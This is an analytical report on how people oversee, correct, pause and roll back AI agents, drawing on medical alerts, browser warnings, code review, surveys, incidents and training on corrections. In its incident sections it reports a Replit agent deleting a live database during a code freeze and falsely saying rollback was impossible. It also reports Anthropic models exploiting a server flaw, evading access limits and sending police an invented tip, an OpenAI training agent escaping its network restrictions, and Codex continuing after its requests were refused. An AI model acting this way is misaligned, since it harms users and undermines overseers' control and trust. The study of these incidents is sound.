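An independent audit could give an estimate sooner. Suppose programmers correct 60 errors during a set of sessions. Auditors then examine the agent's original work, without seeing the corrections, and find 40 errors, 10 of which the programmers had corrected. This suggests that the programmers probably caught about a quarter of all errors, which would put the total at around 240. The calculation assumes that the errors programmers catch are no easier for auditors to find than the rest. In practice, both groups will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is likely to be higher. Separate calculations for shallow and deep errors would reduce that problem, though finding enough deep errors would take a lot of auditing.

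## Overrides and reviews in medicine, web browsers and software teams

Medical researchers have audited how people respond to computer prompts for more than twenty years. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may warn that it interacts with another drug, that the patient is allergic to it, or that the dose is wrong. The doctor can change the order, or override the warning and prescribe the drug anyway. Experts can later read the patient's records and judge whether the override was right. There are also long records of how people respond to web browser warnings and of which defects they fix in code review.

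### Drug warnings that doctors override

Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings in the 17 papers covered by a classic review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006). Newer reviews of drug-interaction warnings found similar rates. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and put the override rate at 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) included 44 studies and found an average of 79.8%. Neither average means much, because the rates in the 2025 review ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

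Many of these overrides were good decisions. Van der Sijs, who led the 2006 review, describes a study in which reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid warnings. The patient may have taken both drugs before without trouble, or may need the treatment enough to justify the risk. In three studies, harm to the patient followed between 2.3% and 6% of overrides. Two of those studies also measured preventable harm, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other.

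Elsewhere the overrides looked much worse. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. One of them, Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, shows how little one can learn from the override rate. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

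| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 62 |
| Kidney problems | 78.0% | 12% | 686 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 530 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 51 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings equally often, but made eleven times as many bad decisions about the kidney warnings. Someone who had only the override rates would have seen no difference. (The judgements aren't perfectly solid either. Each study wrote its own criteria, and the share of interaction overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies.)

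Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, use the same outpatient study to question whether fatigue was the cause. They argue that if doctors were simply tired of warnings, they should have overridden every type at about the same rate. The doctors may instead have underestimated how serious drug interactions are, in which case a clearer warning would help more than fewer warnings. The argument is fair, although four of the eight types of warning had similar override rates, between 77% and 85%.

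Ray and colleagues found that only three of 22 systematic reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. The experiment with Anthropic's testers comes fairly close to this, but it has no individual baselines because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

It is also unclear whether cutting the number of warnings helps. In one hospital study that van der Sijs describes, overrides rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. But van der Sijs's review found no relation between the share of orders that triggered a warning and the share of warnings that doctors overrode, perhaps because there were too few studies. The 2024 review found high override rates even after hospitals had substantially reduced the number of warnings. Similarly, with Yan's screening model for agents, people saw fewer prompts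 but stopped no more of the overreach.

A system can still be useful when people override most of its warnings. If doctors override 90% of warnings, they still change 100 orders for every 1,000 warnings. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderately strong evidence that these systems reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent harm to patients.

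### Making a warning hard to override

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a warning that took real effort to override. It applied when doctors ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, for a patient who was also getting trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine, the university health system where the trial took place, called the warning a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

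The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this warning or to the usual practice, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the near hard stops (111 of 194) and 13.5% of the alerts in the control group (20 of 148).

The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of them came to harm. The board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the new warning was so obviously effective that it would be unethical to give anyone the usual practice.

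Clinicians changed 111 of the 194 orders, compared with about 26 if they had changed them at the control group's rate. The near hard stop led to roughly 85 extra changes and four known delays, or about one delay for every 21 extra changes. The trial's main measure counted an abandoned order as a success even if the patient needed the drug, so it couldn't separate the delays from the extra changes.

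This is strong evidence that friction can change what people do about a warning, because both groups dealt with the same pair of drugs. But effort may not be the whole explanation, since such an unusual obstacle could have convinced doctors that the hospital took this interaction seriously. Fatigue with this particular warning probably wasn't a factor, because there were only 342 alerts among nearly 2,000 clinicians.

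Ordinary hospital records can't separate the effects of friction and seriousness in this way. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital whose review system had three levels of alert. The system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. But the levels covered different kinds of problem, so doctors may have ignored the reminders because they were easy to ignore or because they seemed unimportant.

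### Clicking through browser warnings

The best data on browser warnings don't support the idea, suggested by the near hard stop, that a few extra clicks make people more careful. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, from users who had agreed to share such data. The browsers warned about sites that spread malicious software, phishing sites (which trick people into giving away passwords), and sites whose identity the browser couldn't verify (SSL warnings). The table shows how often people continued to the site and how many clicks it took them.

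| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2%, one click | 23.2%, two clicks |
| Phishing | 9.1%, one click | 18.0%, two clicks |
| Unverified identity (SSL) | 33.0%, three clicks | 70.2%, one click |

Extra clicks went with fewer people proceeding in the SSL row, but with more people proceeding in the malware and phishing rows. Chrome's designers had added the second click to its malware and phishing warnings because they expected it to deter people strongly. In Firefox, about 85% of the people who made the first two clicks on an SSL warning also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when the warning appears, and that further clicks rarely change their minds.

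They didn't design the study to test this and had no data on how many people stopped between the first and second clicks. They also say extra steps might work above some level of difficulty. That would reconcile the browser data with the hospital trial, where the obstacle was much more of a nuisance than a second click.

The accuracy of the warnings better explains the difference between types. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, and at least three-quarters of people heeded them. SSL warnings often came from badly configured but harmless servers. An earlier study found such false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL.

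Part of the gap between the two browsers came from how warnings were counted. By default, Firefox saved a user's choice to accept an unverified site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who turns back from one such site and visits another nine times. Firefox would show two warnings and record that the person clicked through 50% of them, while Chrome would show ten and record 90% for the same behaviour. For the same reason, approval rates for coding agents with different allow-rules aren't comparable, even if their users are equally careful.

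Chrome's SSL warnings also stated the reason for the problem. People continued past 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common type, and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. About half of the decisions to continue came within 1.7 seconds for an untrusted issuer and 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. But an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit to a site, so people may have learned to expect it there, while an expired certificate comes as a surprise.

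*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes a similar process in medicine, arguing that false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so that doctors miss the warnings that matter. If people have stopped reading warnings out of habit, one that looks different might regain their attention, but if they read each warning and reasonably expect it to be false, only more accurate warnings will help.

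Very few people looked for more information. They opened Chrome's explanation in 1.6% of SSL warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's technical details in almost 11,000 warnings. If an agent hides the important part of a request behind a "details" link, users will probably rarely open it. When Hossain and colleagues put the missing facts directly into the prompt, approvals of bad requests fell by more than half.

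The browser study is also a reason for caution about experiments on approval. In laboratory studies of slightly older Firefox SSL warnings, 55% to 80% of people clicked through, compared with 33% in the field. In one of these studies, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have approved the dangerous command more often for similar reasons, although people in ordinary work also approve nearly everything.

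Technical skill may not make people more careful. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and using Linux is only a rough sign of skill, but the result gives some reason to doubt that programmers will read an agent's prompts more closely than other people.

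### What code review finds

A prompt lets people respond only to the problem it presents, but in code review, programmers read a colleague's proposed change and can object to anything in it. If they still tend to object to shallow errors, a one-key control can't be the cause.

Reviewers seem to fix mostly minor things. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% had no effect on what the software visibly did, and fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (Beller et al., 2014) found a similar 75 to 25 split in more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) reported that people at Microsoft expected reviews to catch serious bugs, but the defects that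 reviews found were mainly low-level.

The ratio doesn't show that reviewers overlook functional defects, because nobody knows how many of each kind the code contained. Suppose reviewers find 75 maintainability problems and 25 functional ones. If the code had 300 maintainability problems and 50 functional ones, they found a quarter of the maintainability problems and half of the functional ones, which matter most to users. If it had 100 of each, they found three times the share of maintainability problems.

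Functional defects are probably rarer by the time a reviewer sees the code. Programmers usually run their code before asking for a review, and even light testing will remove many of the faults that make it fail. A larger share of the remaining defects will be ones that tests can't detect, such as confusing names and duplicated code.

Maintainability problems aren't all shallow, either. A misleading name is visible and local, but a reviewer may also object that the whole approach is wrong. That is a structural error as defined for the expense report, although it counts towards the 75%. Conversely, some functional defects are obvious as soon as someone runs the program. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that people prefer shallow errors. *Looks Fine to Me* is more informative about what reviewers miss, because its researchers knew where the defects were.

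Review comments are also an imperfect record of repairs. In the open-source projects, programmers discarded 7% to 35% of them, and 10% to 22% of the changes didn't come from an explicit comment.

### Reviews of changes written by agents

Programmers now review many code changes written by AI agents, usually as pull requests, which a project can accept or reject. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), by Haider and Zimmermann, sorted about 19,000 review comments on such changes. The largest group, 38.5%, was about the code's logic, its features or whether it worked. Style and formatting made up 10.3%, and security 2.9%. Another 10% were reversals, rollbacks or messages to abort, so reviewers undid or stopped work about as often as they discussed its style.

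This looks like more attention to function than the 25% in older studies, but the categories differ. The largest group includes suggestions about new features, which aren't necessarily defects. The labels also came from a language model, and the researchers checked them against one person's labels, as *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out.

Most changes get no comment. Of 6,819 accepted pull requests from agents in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 (22%) had review comments. This isn't unique to agents. Earlier studies cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that 64.7% of pull requests had no comments and another 18% had short notes of approval. Khelifi and colleagues, whose study is described in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, compared pull requests within the same projects and found that people intervened in a smaller share of those written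 by agents than of those written by people. When people did intervene with an agent, they mostly gave guidance, such as explaining the project's conventions.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. It also cites evidence that people often steer the agent through its changes instead of reviewing them independently. Reviewers who help shape the work in this way may be less likely to question its basic approach, though the studies don't test this.

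Convenience may affect how much people comment, though the evidence is slight. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from GitHub's Copilot averaged 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes, the most of the five agents studied. Copilot is also the agent most closely integrated into the page where people review code. But its changes may have needed more correction or come from projects with stricter reviewers. A fair test would need to show reviewers the same changes with and without the integration.

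### Applying these results to agents

Doctors and reviewers usually know more about the work than an agent's user does. A doctor has chosen the drug and met the patient, while the warning comes from software with a limited view of the case, so the doctor often has good grounds to override it. Someone who approves an agent's command is accepting a step they didn't choose and may not understand. The finding that many medical overrides are appropriate is a good reason to distrust raw approval rates, but it isn't evidence that people approve agents' commands appropriately.

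The consequences of refusing differ too. A person who leaves a suspicious website can often find what they want on another one, and a doctor can sometimes prescribe a different antibiotic. If no substitute exists, refusing has more serious consequences, as it did for the four delayed patients. People might refuse an agent's command more readily if the prompt showed a workable alternative, because they wouldn't have to choose between the command and an unknown delay.

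Making every prompt harder to approve would be damaging. The snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues contains 720 Codex actions, of which we again suppose only seven were bad. If each action came to a person with an obstacle like the one in the warfarin trial, and people gave up on 57% of them regardless of merit, they would stop four bad actions and abandon about 408 good ones. The obstacle makes more sense for the few actions that a reviewing model flags as suspicious but can't confidently reject.

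Even a well-designed obstacle would work only on errors that the software can recognise. Drug-interaction software compares an order with a list of known dangers, so it gives no warning when a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis but prescribes a safe combination. The expense report with the wrong accounting basis would also pass every permission check. Catching that error takes something closer to code review, in which a person who knows the purpose of the work reads it.

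## Surveys and incident reports on pausing and rolling back agents

A person can pause an agent or roll back its work without waiting for a warning or a permission prompt. Few experiments have tested either control with agents, but programmers have described how they use such controls, and a few incident reports describe what happened when somebody had to stop an agent or undo its work.

### What programmers say they do

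For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software professionals between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same habits. Thirteen of the interviewees worked at companies with more than 500 employees, and 14 used AI assistants daily. The researchers put the questions about permissions and oversight to the 107 survey respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

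| How respondents oversee agents | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

These shares add up to 269%, so respondents chose about 2.7 approaches on average. The same person might leave an agent alone while it writes tests and follow every step when it works on something important. The survey doesn't show how often people do either.

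Stopping or redirecting the agent was the most common survey answer, but even experienced Claude Code users interrupt only about 9% of turns. The two findings are compatible because someone who interrupts the agent once a week can truthfully say they do it.

The researchers don't report how many people roll work back, but some interviewees considered whether they could undo an agent's actions. One was wary of letting agents delete files, preferred to delete them personally when deletion was justified, and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone, and how.

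Refusing a request isn't always enough to control an agent. The same interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits. A user in that position may have to pause the agent, because there is no longer a request to refuse.

*Let the Agent Do It?* summarises an earlier interview study in which Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight among developers: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. People who choose to review the work afterwards can still send a message or try a rollback, but by then it is too late to edit the plan or stop a harmful step.

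### When people look less closely

Of 115 respondents, 67.0% said they check the agent's displayed reasoning, its logs or the record of its actions. But 42.1% of 107 respondents said they sometimes skim or skip the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another had seen the reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived, which makes it harder to find the faulty step later and roll back to just before it.

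Most respondents (70.1%) pay more attention when the work is important or risky. About a third (31.8%) pay less once the agent has performed reliably several times. That is sensible if they can tell whether it did, but a finance assistant who relaxes after ten good-looking expense reports may have missed the same wrong accounting basis in all of them.

Time pressure can lead people to skip reading an agent's code. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they tested the code and shipped it without reading any of it. Testing may well miss a misunderstood requirement, even though it will catch a program that crashes.

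The survey also gives some reason to doubt people's descriptions of their own habits. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, so at least 24 of the 107 respondents claimed the first but not the second. 76.6% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions.

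Those were different people in a different setting, so the comparison doesn't prove that the respondents exaggerated. But people probably remember more of the requests they stopped to think about than of the ones they clicked through. An eye-tracking study that the researchers cite found a similar gap between what reviewers intended and what they did. Programmers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

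The respondents were also volunteers, many from online communities about software and AI agents, so they may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most programmers. A better study would ask people how they supervise agents and then compare their answers with their logs.

### What a rollback restores

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each prompt and can restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, it keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

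The checkpoints cover much less than the word "rewind" might suggest.

| Change since the checkpoint | What happens when the user restores the files |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a file with its editing tools | The edit disappears |
| The agent changed a file by running a shell command | The change stays |
| A subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) edited a file | The edit usually stays |
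| The user edited a file that the agent hasn't touched | The edit normally stays |
| The user edited a file that the agent also changed | The edit may disappear |
| The agent sent an email or changed a remote database | The email stays sent and the database stays changed |

Anthropic doesn't list emails or remote databases among the limitations, so the last row is an inference from what the checkpoints contain. Anthropic recommends ordinary version control for anything that needs a permanent history.

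Checkpoints can also be far apart. If the finance assistant asks for the whole expense report in a single prompt, the nearest checkpoint predates the report, so a rollback removes the correct rows along with the wrong ones. Asking for the report in four stages would take three more prompts but create three more checkpoints.

Suppose the agent has typed the rows into a plain text file with its editing tools, using the American date format. If the assistant notices before the report goes out, a rollback takes a few key presses. Once the agent has emailed the report, the same key presses fix only the assistant's copy. Restoring the conversation could even make things worse, because the agent would lose its record of having sent the email and might send another without mentioning the first. (If the report is an Excel workbook, the agent may well have written it by running a short program. The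 checkpoint wouldn't cover that file at all.)

Whether work can be rolled back should therefore affect how carefully the assistant checks it. If reading the report takes 2 minutes, and rolling back a file and redoing the work takes 3, reading first saves time only when the chance of finding an error is above two in three. If the report has to be emailed, and retracting and replacing it would take 60 minutes, reading first saves time when that chance is above one in thirty. This assumes that the assistant would discover the error later anyway, which is optimistic for an error in the accounting basis.

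The puzzle experiments suggest that people take less care when undoing is easy. This would do little damage if they took less care only with actions they can undo, but someone used to rolling back files may be just as careless about sending a message, which can't be undone.

### A database that seemed lost

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible, but not whether it happens once in a hundred similar tasks or once in ten million. A failure is reported only if somebody notices it and thinks it worth publishing, and rollbacks that work as intended rarely make the news.

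In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells a tool for building software from written requests, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable in a post that LatestLY quotes. Lemkin had put a freeze on code changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

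That instruction should have let Lemkin veto each change, but it worked only if the agent followed it. A permission prompt built into the software would have been harder for the agent to skip.

Lemkin noticed the deletion himself. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. It was wrong about this. Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean without the agent. He posted about both the loss and the recovery on July 18, so he probably didn't believe for long that the data was gone.

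Replit's documentation gave him a reason to try a rollback. The Stack quotes the company's explanation that a rollback reverses database changes as well as edits by the user and the agent. But the passage refers to the development environment, and the agent had deleted live data, so a user could reasonably have been unsure whether a rollback would restore it.

The case qualifies the rule for when a correction is worth making, because people act on their own estimate of the chance of success, which may be far from the real one. Suppose a rollback takes 10 minutes, has an even chance of working, and would save 50 hours of rebuilding. Trying it saves about 25 hours on average, but a person who believes the agent's claim that it won't work will not try. The error then stays, even though it is obvious and the control is easy to use. Software that displayed what each checkpoint covers would be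 a better guide to whether a rollback can work than the agent that had just deleted the data.

Masad announced a planning-only mode for the agent, improvements to rollback, and automatic separation of development and live databases. The separation seems the most valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake in time.

### A false tip that nobody saw for ten weeks

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on October 9, 2026, describes several kinds of unintended action by the company's models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government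 agencies.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

Philadelphia police said they had received one of the forms. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to tell police that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that the model's instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general.

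Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. On these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police.

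By then, pausing the agent was pointless and there was nothing on Anthropic's side to roll back. The company could only tell the recipient to disregard the message. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the website had never forwarded it to them. A spam filter had limited the damage by luck rather than through oversight.

A single refusal on July 18 would have prevented the episode. The error was fairly shallow, since anyone who compared the message with the web page could have seen that the model had invented the message. Nobody checked, so making correction even easier would have made no difference.

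Requiring approval for every form would have helped only if someone was there to read the requests, and it would have greatly slowed the tests. Anthropic chose to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

In another case in the same report, a model was supposed to stop just before submitting forms on a different government website, but it submitted them. A planned stopping point, like Lemkin's instruction to show every change, doesn't help if the agent can go past it.

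### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, including those that train and test agents. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which is faster than finding the right person to shut down an agent.

Other AI models monitor the jobs and can raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), the monitoring system then sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run and rejects the request if it doesn't. The wait of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

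If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. A fault can therefore make OpenAI lose a lot of research time, but it shouldn't leave an agent running without a way to stop it. That is probably the right tradeoff for a pause button.

An incident on September 20 suggests how much time the system could save. An agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) recounts the incident from OpenAI's report in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

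Here the monitoring was quick but stopping the run was slow, the reverse of the Philadelphia case. The run ended about 162 minutes after the first question. If someone had decided to stop it when they acknowledged the alert, a 35-second halt would have ended it after about 16 minutes. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, and Stan's account doesn't show how much of the delay was spent deciding and how much carrying out the decision. Control Room would shorten the time spent deciding only where the monitoring system pauses jobs without waiting for a person, which will also stop some harmless jobs.

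OpenAI reported the 35-second figure for its research jobs, and it does not measure how quickly an ordinary user can stop a commercial agent. An agent can also do something irreversible in 35 seconds. For example, an agent that sends a message every five seconds could send seven more before it stopped, and stopping it would not recall them.

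## What happens when corrections become training data

When a developer trains an agent on people's corrections, an uncorrected error can harm more than the piece of work that contains it. If one user doesn't correct an error, the agent may learn to repeat it for everyone else. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its agent Composer on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns these reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

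### How silence becomes approval

An error enters the data as an error only if someone notices it and thinks it worth the effort of correcting. The record also has to show what was wrong. In one session that Baumann and colleagues collected, a user asked the agent to update a README file, and it started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. A developer reading this can see that something went wrong but has to work out what it was.

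All other work enters the data uncorrected. If the developer treats the lack of correction as approval, training makes similar work more likely. Errors that people often correct become rarer, while those they rarely correct can persist or become more common.

The worked example with shallow and deep errors can show how many labels this gets wrong. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 expense reports, of which 600 are correct, 200 have only a shallow error and 200 have only a deep one. As before, people notice 90% of the shallow errors and 10% of the deep ones, and they don't correct a shallow error if fixing it takes 6 minutes.

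| | Correction costs 6 minutes | Correction costs 1 minute | Costs 1 minute, and noticing of deep errors halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow errors corrected | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Deep errors corrected | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Reports counted as approved | 980 | 800 | 810 |
| Approved reports that contain an error | 380 (39%) | 200 (25%) | 210 (26%) |
| Deep errors as a share of those | 47% | 90% | 90% |

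The easier control makes the labels more accurate overall, because far fewer shallow errors count as approved. But 180 deep errors still count as good work, the same number as before, and crowding out would raise that number to 190.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for a report that nobody corrects and 0 for a report that somebody corrects. With the 1-minute control, a correct report earns 1 on average, a report with a deep error earns 0.9, and a report with a shallow error earns 0.1. Training therefore penalizes the shallow error nine times as much as the deep one, although the deep error wastes 24 times as much time.

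The agent can also learn to avoid behaviour that would prevent deep errors, such as asking a question. Suppose it doesn't know which accounting basis to use and would guess right half the time. Guessing earns 0.95 on average. Asking would always produce a correct report, but guessing would earn more if the software counted more than 5% of users' reactions to the question as dissatisfaction. Each guess would waste an average of 54 minutes, while answering the question might take one minute.

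### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general theory of how a machine can learn from feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice among options. Each option leads to some behaviour by the robot, and the person tends to choose the option whose behaviour they value most:

$$P(\text{choice})=\frac{e^{\beta\,r(\text{choice})}}{\sum_{\text{options}}e^{\beta\,r(\text{option})}}$$

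Here *r* is the value of the behaviour that an option leads to, and *β* is how reliably the person picks the best option. Someone watching a robot can switch it off or do nothing. Switching it off is evidence that stopping was better than what the robot was about to do, and doing nothing is evidence that carrying on was better.

That inference fails if the person didn't notice the problem or didn't think it worth the effort. To see how badly, let *d* be how much better stopping would be, *k* the effort of stopping, and *n* the chance of noticing. People then stop the robot with probability

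$$P(\text{stop})=\frac{n}{1+e^{-\beta(d-k)}}$$

The original theory corresponds to *n* = 1 and *k* = 0. With *β* = 1 and *d* = 2, it predicts that people will stop the robot 88% of the time. If stopping takes an effort of 3, they stop it only 27% of the time, and a learner that leaves out effort will estimate that carrying on is better by 1. If stopping takes no effort but people notice the problem only 10% of the time, they stop the robot about 9% of the time, and the learner will estimate that carrying on is better by 2.3. In both cases, people prefer that the robot stop, but the learner infers that they prefer it to carry on.

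Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that people might weigh the robot's performance against their own effort, and that the theory could easily include this. They find it especially interesting when people can choose between kinds of feedback, because that choice is informative too. In one simulation, a person could correct a robot's path or switch it off. A learner that took account of the option the person hadn't used learned more than one that ignored it. But when the simulated person chose at random and the learner assumed the choice was deliberate, the learner's beliefs were far off.

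Similarly, if a user refuses an agent's proposed command because refusing takes one key press, a learning algorithm might wrongly treat the refusal as evidence that no written correction would have helped.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more. Someone who overlooks the wrong accounting basis is in much the same position, since they can't choose to correct an error they haven't seen.

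In simulations with simple grid worlds, such mistakes often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type the researchers tested. The worst results came when the learner's set of the person's possible choices wrongly included the best option and left out some options the person did have. The simulations show that the problem can be serious, but they don't measure how often it is serious with real users.

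### Methods that learn from edits

Methods for learning from corrections differ in how they treat the absence of a correction. RLIF, a 2023 method for training robots, penalises behaviour that leads a person to intervene and treats all other behaviour as good.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a writing assistant that learns from changes to its drafts. After a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that might explain it, such as "bullet points". The assistant then uses this description on similar tasks. If the person edits little or nothing, the assistant treats the preference it had assumed as correct and stores it.

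The method measures an edit by how many word fragments change, which is a reasonable measure of typing but a poor measure of how much the edit matters. Changing an exchange rate from 1.25 to 1.15 alters very little text, so the method could count an important correction as evidence that the draft was fine.

Gao and colleagues tested the assistant with GPT-4 in place of a user. The simulated user checked every draft against its preferences and edited any that didn't satisfy them, so it never skipped an edit to save effort. Its preferences were also mostly about style and format, which are easy to see. The experiment fairly tested whether the assistant could learn a preference from edits, but it included almost none of the errors that real users would miss.

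A follow-up paper, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), compares three ways of training on edits, which differ greatly in how they treat outputs that users leave unedited.

| What the model learns from | What happens when nobody edits the response |
|---|---|
| The final text, as an example to imitate | The model learns to reproduce the response, including any hidden errors |
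| A comparison that favours the edited text over the original | The two texts are identical, so the model learns nothing |
| The size of the edit, as a cost to minimise | The response gets the best possible score |

Comparisons are therefore the safest of the three methods in this respect, because they don't reward the model for making deep errors that nobody corrects, although they don't teach it to avoid them either. However, Misra and colleagues combine the methods by training several models and gradually favouring whichever needs the least editing, so a lack of edits again counts in a model's favour at the last stage.

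The paper's mathematical analysis assumes that people are more likely to change a worse response into a better one than the reverse, by a ratio that depends on how much better it is. It has no separate term for whether people notice an error or how much effort it takes to fix. The paper also defines the best model partly by how little people edit its responses, so a model can score well because its errors are hard to see. It argues that edits should be of reasonable quality because users need the result. That is a good reason to trust the edits people make, but not to assume that the responses they leave unedited are correct.

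Other methods generalize from a correction. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which lets a user branch off from an earlier point in an agent's run and compares the two versions. After a user changed the design of a web page this way, the agent wrote itself a rule to confirm the visual style before building anything. If a user corrected a deep error, a rule like this could keep it from recurring, but this user corrected something plainly visible.

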